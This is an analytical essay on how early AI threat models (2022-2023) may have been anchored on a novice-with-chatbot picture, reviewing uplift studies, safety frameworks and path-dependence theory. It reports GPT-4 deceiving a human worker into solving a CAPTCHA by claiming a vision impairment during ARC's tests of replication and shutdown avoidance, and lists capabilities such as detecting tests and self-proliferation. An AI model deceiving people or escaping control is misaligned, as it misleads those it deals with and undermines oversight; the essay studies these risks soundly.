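# Anchoring and institutional inertia in early AI threat models

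## What a threat model is and what it means for one to be anchored

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, with which capability, by which steps and in which setting. Developers of large AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, publish threat models of how those systems could contribute to a catastrophe. Security engineers wrote threat models for computer networks long before anyone wrote them for AI. AI companies and governments produced their first ones in 2022 and 2023, and many of these centred on a person with little training who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon of mass destruction. AI systems have since become much better at working as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps with a browser, a terminal or other software. A threat model from the chatbot period may or may not suit these agents. If it does not and people keep using it, one possible explanation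 is anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to stay too close to a first estimate or picture even when new evidence should move them further.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model has an actor, a capability, a chain of steps, a setting and a harm. Each part affects how people design tests and write rules, and this is easiest to see by taking one case and changing one part at a time. Suppose a novice (someone with at most basic training in the relevant field) uses a chatbot at home to make a biological weapon that kills many people.

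The actor in a threat model determines whom researchers study. If the actor is a novice with a chatbot, researchers recruit novices, give some the chatbot and others only the internet, and measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI system than with a stated baseline. Suppose 10 in 100 novices finish a laboratory task with the internet alone and 20 in 100 finish it with the chatbot. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a doubling. If the participants were instead trained virologists, 95 in 100 of whom finish without help, no system could show more than five points of uplift on that task, so the researchers would need a harder task as well as different people. If the actor is an AI agent working alone, uplift no longer applies, because there is no person whose performance can be compared with and without help.

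Capability is what the AI system contributes to the attempt, such as textbook knowledge or skill at working out why an experiment failed. It determines what goes into the evaluation suite, the set of tests that a developer or institute runs to find out whether a model has a dangerous capability. Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge, but diagnosing a failed experiment takes a different skill, and a model that scores high on one won't necessarily score high on the other.

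The steps in a threat model determine which tests matter most. If an attempt needs every step to succeed, and the steps are independent, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Perfect help with a step that people already manage nine times in ten raises the overall chance by only a ninth, while perfect help with a step they manage one time in ten multiplies it by ten. Whoever writes a threat model therefore has to judge which step is the bottleneck, and testers who inherit a mistaken judgement can end up taking precise measurements of the wrong step.

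Different settings require different test equipment. A tester who gives the model only a text box learns little about what it would do with a terminal and an internet connection. Safeguards also depend on the setting. A filter on harmful questions is useful in a chat window, but it does little to stop an agent that causes harm without being asked a harmful question.

Developers use the harm in a threat model to define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which their policies require stronger safeguards or a halt. They publish these thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. For example, a developer might set a threshold at significant help to a novice in making a weapon that could kill thousands. The actor, the capability and the scale of harm in that threshold all come from the threat model. An ability to injure people one at a time would not cross this threshold,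 however many were injured in total.

Developers also use red teaming, in which people play the attacker and look for ways to make a system do harm, without being tied to a fixed list of questions. (The term comes from military exercises in which one side played the enemy.) Red-teamers can find dangers that the threat model's writers never considered, although less often if their instructions tell them which attacker to play.

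### Anchoring in individuals

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. The estimates therefore differed by 20 points, more than a third of the 55-point difference between the meaningless starting numbers. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

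People can also produce the anchor themselves. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the students multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted upwards by far too little. This is closer to the position of people who write threat models, because they also start from a partial analysis of their own.

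People also misjudge the probability of chains of steps. Maya Bar-Hillel offered her subjects bets on coloured marbles. Drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that is 90 per cent red has a probability of 0.9 to the seventh power, or 0.48, and most subjects preferred this bet to one with a probability of 0.50. Drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10 per cent red has a probability of 0.52, but most subjects preferred the 0.50 bet. Tversky and Kahneman attribute both preferences to people starting from the chance of a single draw and adjusting too little. People therefore overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will go wrong. A detailed route to disaster is a chain of steps, while the total danger from many dissimilar routes is the chance that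 at least one of them leads to disaster. If the result carries over, people who start from one vivid route will tend to overestimate its probability and underestimate the combined probability of the others.

These findings may not carry over to a company or a ministry, since applying them there is an analogy. The subjects were individuals who produced a number on the spot, whereas a safety framework has many authors and takes months, and most of its important judgements are not numbers. A wheel of fortune also contains no information about Africa, but the people who first write a threat model usually know something, so their successors have good reason to stay fairly close to it. Tversky and Kahneman themselves called the mental shortcuts they studied "usually effective". They also treated the habit of underrating dangers that are hard to imagine as a separate problem, and an omission from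 an early threat model may owe more to that habit than to any anchor. The analogy does suggest a pattern to look for, in which people start somewhere, move in the right direction and stop short, but explaining why an organisation would do this requires an account of how organisations work.

### Inertia and path dependence

One link between the two levels comes from political science. Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that people in complex and opaque settings absorb information that confirms their existing "mental maps" and filter out information that contradicts them, and that whole groups come to share such maps.

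Institutional inertia is the tendency of organisations to keep their categories, routines and staff after the reasons for them have changed. It can occur without any filtering of evidence. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained it as a by-product of qualities that help organisations survive. Customers, funders and courts favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. This requires doing things in much the same way each time, and the routines that make that possible also make change hard. The organisations that survive therefore tend to be inert. Hannan and Freeman added that changing an organisation's core, such as its mission or main technology, raises its risk of failure for a while, so reluctance to change may be prudent. They considered an organisation inert if it reorganises more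 slowly than its environment changes. By this definition, a team that rebuilds its tests every two years could be quick in one field and far too slow in AI.

Path dependence is a process in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so that the order of events affects the outcome. The economist Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had the machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. An encyclopedia entry on *path dependence* gives railways as another case, since a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use the same one. W. Brian Arthur built a general model of competing technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur,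 1989) showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily dislodge. An earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), points out that the outcome can be inefficient even when every individual choice is rational. This matters for AI threat models because path dependence can produce the same stubbornness as anchoring without the error of judgement that anchoring involves.

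Pierson takes four sources of this self-reinforcement from Arthur, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI testing. Set-up costs are high (a laboratory trial needs approvals, protocols and trained staff). People learn by doing, so a team runs its old test better than it would run a new one. Coordination helps, because outsiders can compare two companies' results only if the companies ran similar tests. And expectations are self-fulfilling, as when a young company adopts the risk categories it expects regulators to adopt. Pierson thinks such processes are stronger in politics than in markets, because few competitors are ready to replace a public institution that performs badly, and good performance is hard to measure.

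### The urn

The Pólya urn, a mathematical model, shows how much an early accident can matter. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

Before the first draw the colours are in the same position, so the expected long-run share of red is one half. Suppose that the first draw is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one blue, and red's share is 2/3. On the next draw red comes up with probability 2/3, which lifts the share to 3/4, and blue comes up with probability 1/3, which cuts it to 1/2. The expected share after that draw is

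2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3,

the same as before it. This is true at every stage. With R red balls among N, the expected share after one more draw is

R/N × (R + 1)/(N + 1) + (N − R)/N × R/(N + 1) = R/N.

Later draws will move the share of red balls up or down, but on average they leave it unchanged, so a single red draw at the start also raises the expected long-run share from 1/2 to 2/3. If the urn had started with fifty balls of each colour, the same draw would have raised it from 50 per cent to about 50.5.

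In any single run, the share of red settles toward a value that nobody can know in advance. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* shows that, from a start of one ball of each color, every long-run share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After a first red draw, larger shares of red become more probable, but by the survey's formula blue still ends up in the majority in a quarter of runs.

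Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, objects to the urn as the standard picture of path dependence because only the number of draws of each colour matters. Three reds followed by a blue leave the same urn as a blue followed by three reds, and each sequence has a probability of 1 in 20. The first draw has a large effect because the urn is nearly empty. Page also shows that self-reinforcement is neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter in the long run. A constraint can be enough. If a budget pays for only one large study, choosing that study excludes the others, even if it doesn't become more attractive with use.

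A small change to the rules removes the lasting effect of the early draws. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour, the survey reports that the share returns to one half, whatever happened at the start. But the expected imbalance shrinks so slowly that halving it takes roughly 10^150 times as many draws. An organisation may therefore have some way of correcting itself and still stay wrong for too long.

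### Telling anchoring from mere persistence

The urn also shows why anchoring can be hard to diagnose from the outside. Suppose someone picks a coin's bias at random, with every bias equally likely, then tosses the coin repeatedly, counting heads as red. The survey uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti to show that the coin produces each sequence of colours with exactly the same probability as the urn. An observer who sees only the colours therefore cannot tell whether red keeps coming up because early reds made later ones more likely, as in the urn, or because the coin was biased towards red from the start.

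A developer's yearly decision to test novices with a chatbot can be compared to the red draws. The first decision may have made the later ones easier and more natural, or the developer may have looked afresh every year and found that novices with chatbots were still the most serious danger. The list of decisions would be identical in both cases, so persistence alone doesn't show which one happened. Keeping a test also has ordinary merits, since people can compare this year's model with last year's only if both were given the same test.

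Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence from outside the list. Anchoring is a reasonable diagnosis when (1) evidence against the threat model was available at the time, (2) a workable alternative existed, (3) the threat model stayed the same or changed late, and (4) no stated reason justified keeping it.

The requirement that the evidence was available at the time guards against hindsight. It resembles a standard that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis proposed and Pierson discusses. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if people did the best they could with the information they had, their mistake was unavoidable and it is unreasonable to call the outcome inefficient. They are interested only in errors that someone could have remedied. Pierson replies that this may be the right standard for policy advice but is too narrow for explaining why things turned out as they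 did. He is right about explanation in general, but the stricter standard is the fair one for a charge of anchoring, because the charge implies that people should have moved further than they did.

A workable alternative must be something people could have built with the methods and staff available at the time. Economists apply a similar requirement to the term lock-in. According to a FindLaw entry on path dependence, it means confinement to something bad, "or at least a lock-out of something better". Many of the famous examples can be challenged on this point, and Pierson acknowledges that critics deny the losing technologies were superior. Lateness should be measured from when the contrary evidence appears, so a four-year-old threat model may be one month late, or not late at all.

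Stated reasons are the hardest thing to judge. Organisations do not publish everything they think, so they may have had a reason they never wrote down, and a reason they did publish may be poor or an afterthought. Commercial pressure may be the cause even when a case meets all four conditions, because a company is unlikely to put on record that it kept a convenient threat model to avoid delaying a product.

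## The threat models written in 2022 and 2023

If AI threat models have been anchored, their starting point was a small group of papers, company reports and policies published between March 2022 and December 2023, along with one appearance before the US Senate. Several of these deal at least partly with a novice using a chatbot, which is what the group is known for, but the earliest involved neither a novice nor a chatbot.

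### Chemists with a specialised model

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new science might affect the chemical and biological weapons conventions. For the 2021 meeting, it asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, how people could misuse the kind of AI the company built. The staff had never considered the question. Their software generated possible medicines and normally penalised molecules that looked toxic. They changed it to favour toxic molecules, and in less than six hours it generated 40,000 that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents, as Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The software ran on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems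 Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons, Researchers Warn*.

Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, published the exercise in March 2022 with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi. It showed what specialists could do with their own software on their own machines. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from Lentzos's university, King's College London, presented the paper as a "wake-up call" to people who use AI in drug discovery. That audience fits a danger that comes from professional tools.

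The exercise is weaker evidence than the figure of 40,000 makes it seem. The molecules existed only on a computer, and their toxicity was predicted rather than measured. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed AI-designed chemical weapons as an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. An attacker who can't make or deliver an existing agent gains little from a list of new ones. The exercise therefore matters most if design is the bottleneck, but nothing in the exercise shows that it is. Officials still took an interest, and Ekins lists later contacts with the White House, the FBI and the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

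### GPT-4 and the search engine

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to test it for dangers. It released ChatGPT in November and GPT-4 the following March. More than 50 experts contributed to the work reported in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on risks and safeguards published with the model.

The report covers twelve areas of risk, and the novice with a chatbot appears in the one on weapons. Testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on a set of questions and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours without any loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the model's information would be most useful to individuals and non-state actors without formal scientific training. It also noted that a weapon requires materials and laboratory equipment as well as information, and that these are often hard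 to get. GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, and the longer ones contained more errors. The testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose.

Some experts were unimpressed. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who spent about ten hours testing GPT-4, told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that she had looked for anything that made it much more dangerous than Google and did not find it very alarming (Gaulkin, 2023, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*). John Burden of the University of Cambridge doubted that research was the main obstacle for someone who wants such a weapon. He thought the biggest risk at the time was a bad actor, possibly a state, using AI directly to work out harmful compounds, which is much closer to the drug-discovery case than to a novice using a chatbot.

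OpenAI had also arranged tests in which GPT-4 did more than answer questions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, put the model in a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a system could make money, replicate and avoid being shut down. It could not, although in one task it got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. The result was preliminary because ARC had not fine-tuned the model (given it extra training for the task) or tested the final version. Another tester connected GPT-4 to literature search, chemical databases and planning software to find purchasable alternatives to a harmless drug. Both an early AI agent and a skilled user equipped with tools had therefore been described in print by March 2023.

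The other risk areas included privacy, cybersecurity and economic impacts. In the section on influence operations, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. Another section covered overreliance, which can cause harm without an attacker because users trust the model too much and miss its mistakes. OpenAI expected this problem to grow as models became more capable and more widely used.

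### Nine capabilities and one hour in a classroom

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, set out what developers ought to test for. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. They named nine dangerous capabilities, and said the list was incomplete:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
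- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, such as knowing when it is under test
- self-proliferation, meaning the ability to escape and run copies of itself

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities. Weapons acquisition is one of them, but several of the others matter mainly if the AI system itself is the actor. The paper recommends that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that a malicious user had access to it or that the model itself pursued the wrong goals. It defines "extreme" as something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on the scale of a war between states.

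Shevlane and colleagues warned that nobody could anticipate every pathway to extreme harm, and wanted developers' tests to cover as many plausible threat models as possible. They suggested that models might need checks even before a company used them internally, and pointed out that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation. Theirs was the broadest of these documents, but what testers could measure still influenced its scope. It left out structural risk, which depends heavily on how a system interacts with wider social and economic forces, so tests of a model reveal less about it. It also left out the risk that a model performs an important task incompetently, for which the team thought existing tests were the most relevant.

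A month later, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise that matches the stereotype exactly. In a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level scientific training abstained. Each group had one hour, one computer and a selection of chatbots, including GPT-4 with a limit of 25 questions. They tried to get the chatbots to guide them through planning a deliberate pandemic. The chatbots named possible pathogens, outlined how people obtain them, and seldom refused. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified pandemic-class agents, language models would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

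This conclusion goes well beyond what an hour of conversation can establish. The exercise involved no laboratory work. Every group had chatbots, so there was no baseline for measuring uplift, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices. They had already heard experts discuss biological risks. Soice and colleagues relied on the groups' own reports and called the work a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. They conceded that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic, though they attributed this mainly to limited public knowledge of suitable pathogens.

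Specialised software remained part of the debate. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), also from June, distinguishes the risks of language models, which could give more people access to existing knowledge and capabilities, from those of tools built for biological design.

### The two-to-three-year forecast

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put a timeframe on the novice threat model when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. The hearing was on principles for AI regulation, and he also submitted the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). He described short-term risks such as bias and long-term risks to humanity as a whole, but said the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023).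 His main example was biological weapons. In remarks quoted by Fox News, he said that some steps in making them require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes his warning that, extrapolating from current systems to those expected in two to three years, there was a substantial risk that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more actors to carry out large-scale attacks.

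The next day, Anthropic published an account of the underlying work. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported that the company had spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who questioned its model through an interface without the usual monitoring and enforcement. They began by defining threat models, which meant deciding what information was dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate it had to be. They found that the model sometimes gave detailed, accurate answers at an expert level, though infrequently in most areas, and that larger models did better. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could let a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone and complete some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It judged both effects to be "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the risks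 could materialise in two to three years rather than five or more.

Counting from July 2023, the forecast period ran from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Outsiders had little evidence for judging the forecast, because Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive and gave no figures for how often the model succeeded. Anthropic also still wanted to run an experiment comparing the model with a search engine, so the claim about speeding up a bad actor was based on expert judgement and a trend across model sizes. The forecast was also only about models without safeguards, and Anthropic had already put filters on its public model. The absence of an attack by mid-2026 would therefore not refute the forecast, and a fair check would have to look at what models without safeguards can help people do.

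Anthropic expected models to become better at biology with access to tools, and did not assume they would remain plain chatbots. It wanted to repeat its experiments on models that use tools, and urged developers to increase their efforts before a new generation of such models arrived. It called the biology work a "test project" for a method it hoped to use in many areas, and mentioned deception by AI systems as a longer-term risk.

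### From lists to commitments

Until the autumn of 2023, authors had described dangers and recommended tests. Companies then began to promise specific actions if tests found particular dangers, so it mattered much more which dangers were listed.

When Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, it named two sources of catastrophe. One was deliberate misuse, such as terrorists or state actors creating biological weapons. The other was a model causing destruction by acting autonomously, against its designers' intent. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. The last condition is close to the idea of uplift. The word "directly" makes the definition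 fit poorly with harms that build up through many users' habits, like overreliance.

OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. The framework had four Tracked Risk Categories (later called Tracked Categories): cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI graded risk in each as low, medium, high or critical. The actors ranged from people with basic training to experts, states and models acting without human help. OpenAI said it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to set off. It also wanted a fairly compact list, with separate categories so that it could use specialists in each field.

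Nine months earlier, OpenAI had reported on twelve areas of risk. The framework's four categories include some of them, such as deception, which became part of persuasion. Privacy, economic impacts and overreliance have no category of their own because OpenAI meant the framework only for catastrophic risks, and it pointed to separate work on problems such as bias and hallucination. Under the framework, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk in any tracked category remained high after safeguards. Researchers could still study risks outside the four categories, but those risks could not block a release under this rule.

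OpenAI called its list of four risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual search for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk it had not yet recognised. It would follow new research and watch for misuse of its products. A dedicated Preparedness team would make the case for any new category in its monthly report, with evidence for and against. A Safety Advisory Group would assess the case and the company's leadership would decide, though the board could reverse the decision. This was a real mechanism for revision, and unusually specific compared with the other documents. It also put the burden of proof on whoever wanted a change, and the four original categories would stay in place unless someone made a case against them.

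### How the documents compare with their reputation

| Document | Actor | Tool | Setting | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekins and co-authors, March 2022 | Specialist chemists | Software that designs molecules | A company's own computers | New chemical weapons |
| OpenAI, system card, March 2023 | Untrained people in the weapons section; propagandists, hackers or the model itself elsewhere | GPT-4, sometimes with other software | Mostly a text box; a cloud server for the autonomy test | Twelve areas, from biased answers to weapons |
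| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Malicious users or the model itself | Future general-purpose models | Testing, internal use and public release | Mass death, vast economic damage or political breakdown |
| Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | People without scientific training | Several chatbots | A chat window | A pandemic |
| Amodei and Anthropic, July 2023 | Bad actors who lack specialist knowledge | Language models, increasingly with tools | Direct use of a model without safeguards | Large-scale biological attacks |
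| Anthropic, scaling policy, September 2023 | Terrorists, states or the model itself | Increasingly capable models | Use by an attacker, or a model acting on its own | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, framework, December 2023 | Novices, experts, states or the model itself | Advanced models with tools and extra training | Training as well as release | Catastrophes in four categories |

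Only the classroom exercise limits itself to an untrained person using a chatbot through a chat window. In four of the seven rows, the model itself can be the actor. By December 2023, plenty of official text covered autonomous agents, cyberattacks and mass persuasion.

The documents look narrower when one compares the evidence for each danger. The evidence on biology included the 150 hours of expert work, the classroom exercise and a forecast with a date, while the evidence on autonomy was ARC's preliminary test, which GPT-4 failed. This difference alone could explain why biology received more attention, and reasonably so, because a worrying result calls for a quicker response than a reassuring one. But ARC had tested early versions of one model, and OpenAI stated that the released version had a longer memory for text and better problem-solving, which were both relevant to the limits ARC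 had found. ARC's result was therefore a good reason to test again rather than assume that autonomy was a distant problem.

### Why the novice became prominent

The chatbot was the product people were using. After ChatGPT's release, researchers in many fields tried to trick it into revealing dangerous information and posted the results, as Gaulkin describes. Anyone with an account could do this, while an experiment like ARC's required custom software, a server and early access to the model. ChatGPT's popularity helps explain why the threat model caught on, but it cannot fully explain where the idea came from, because OpenAI had started recruiting its experts three months before the release.

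Search engines then provided an obvious baseline. Kahn compared GPT-4 with Google, OpenAI's testers put the same questions to both, and Anthropic planned a similar comparison. The comparison is easy to make and sensible for a person looking for information. No equally simple baseline existed for an agent that acts alone, or for a chemist whose specialised software already does more than a search engine can.

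The choice of experts also mattered. OpenAI recruited people with experience in risks it had already identified, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It acknowledged that this probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". In 2022 nobody had decades of experience with autonomous AI agents, but an established profession studied biological and chemical weapons and could write questions and grade the answers. Anthropic noted that the national security community had a wealth of expertise to draw on.

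Governments were also ready to listen. Anthropic said that one advantage of working on national security was that governments are "naturally familiar with" it. Officials can more easily act on a threat model that fits within an existing department. A few days before the Senate hearing, Anthropic had joined commitments at the White House to test AI systems for risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. At the hearing, senators from both parties concentrated on biological attack, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, although Amodei had also raised nearer and more distant risks.

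These four reasons concern what was easy to test, compare, staff and explain, and have little to do with how large the danger is. But there was also a strong argument for worrying about novices. Few people have the skills to cause a pandemic, and fewer still want to. If AI removed the need for those skills, the number of people able to kill on that scale would increase sharply. Soice and colleagues pointed out that COVID-19 had already killed more people than a large nuclear explosion in a major city would. This argument alone could have led someone who had never heard of ChatGPT or the White House commitments to put biological weapons near the top of the list. It depends on whether chatbots replace the skills, including the practical ones, and by the end of 2023 none of these documents contained an experiment that measured this.

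## Biological tests built around a novice with a chatbot

In January 2024 RAND, an American policy research organisation, and OpenAI each published an experiment in which people planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and others with only the internet. Neither experiment was limited to novices, but most later ones were, partly because developers' safety policies had come to require stronger safeguards for models that could help novices.

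### Two experiments on planning

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked teams of three to play a malicious group planning a biological attack. The researchers wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and gave each scenario to three teams. One team had only the internet, while the other two also had a chatbot from the summer of 2023, each using a different one. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that good logistics could not fully make up for hopeless biology.

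Teams with chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without them. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time, so the result is no evidence of an effect in either direction. No plan reached the satisfactory range, which began at 7. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, so the study partly tested that chatbot's safeguards.

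RAND suggested that each of these teams include a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one with experience of language models, so they were not teams of novices. To see how much prior knowledge mattered, Mouton and colleagues added three more teams, all with chatbots. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15. The third team was skilled at getting round a chatbot's refusals, and its plan scored highest. But it got its biology mainly from published papers, and only four experts graded its plan, outside the formal procedure that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. No inexperienced team worked with the internet alone, so the results cannot show how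 much the chatbots helped novices.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports the other experiment. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating and using a biological weapon. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

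GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. Experts gained more than students on both measures, but neither group's gain in accuracy was statistically significant, and the two groups used different versions of the model. Only the experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, so refusals may account for part of the students' smaller gain. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups. The results did justify a second trial in which both groups used the same unrestricted model.

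Matthew Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people were reading too much into both null results. He pointed out that the participants had only found information or written plans, and that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with more participants. Critics of OpenAI's analysis also objected to a statistical correction that set a stricter standard for significance, without which the results would have been significant. OpenAI's scoring also gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

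AI could give more people access to known threats or help someone create new ones. OpenAI tested the first risk because it believed that the main strength of current systems was synthesising existing information. This was a fair description of the GPT-4 in the trial, which could not browse the web or run data analysis, but it would become less convincing as models learned to do more than summarise.

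### What question sets measure

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers also rely on question sets that a model can answer in minutes. One of the best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are meant to cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but safe to publish. Like other multiple-choice tests, WMDP measures knowledge rather than practical problem-solving.

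The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, comes closer to practical work because its questions are about experiments that have gone wrong. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude models' scores on the test went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. That baseline was demanding because the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

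But a model that can diagnose a failed experiment from an expert's description may be much less useful to a beginner. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the questions in such tests, using technical terms, and that people often treat the scores as a guide to how much a model would help novices. A novice has to notice the problem, describe it, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the advice by hand, perhaps over several weeks. A test that supplies a well-formed question skips these steps, so it is better evidence of how much a model would help a trained user. Developers have nevertheless used such tests as evidence about untrained users.

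### From written plans to the laboratory

In 2024 Anthropic ran a small trial in a real laboratory. Eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to improve the results. Anthropic did not treat the pilot as strong evidence about uplift, though it took the result as a sign that practical skill may be less of an obstacle than many people thought.

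Anthropic again used written plans to test the Claude 4 models, which it released in 2025. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who used the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Other accounts usually report that the Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, though the text of Anthropic's post doesn't give that figure. A score 2.53 times as high doesn't make a plan 2.53 times as likely to work, because a single critical mistake can ruin an otherwise good plan.

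When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including automated filters that check users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous biological material. These filters can also hinder legitimate biologists. Anthropic acted because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background who tried to develop biological weapons, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. This early threshold worked much as its designers intended, since the company strengthened its safeguards before anyone had demonstrated the harm. The activation came 22 months after Amodei told the Senate that the danger might be two to three years away.

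Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. The trial by Hong and colleagues appears to be this one, since it fits Anthropic's description and had the same two funders. Walsh had warned that company funding would leave a perceived conflict of interest. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on the design but gave them no authority over it, and registered their main outcome in advance. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

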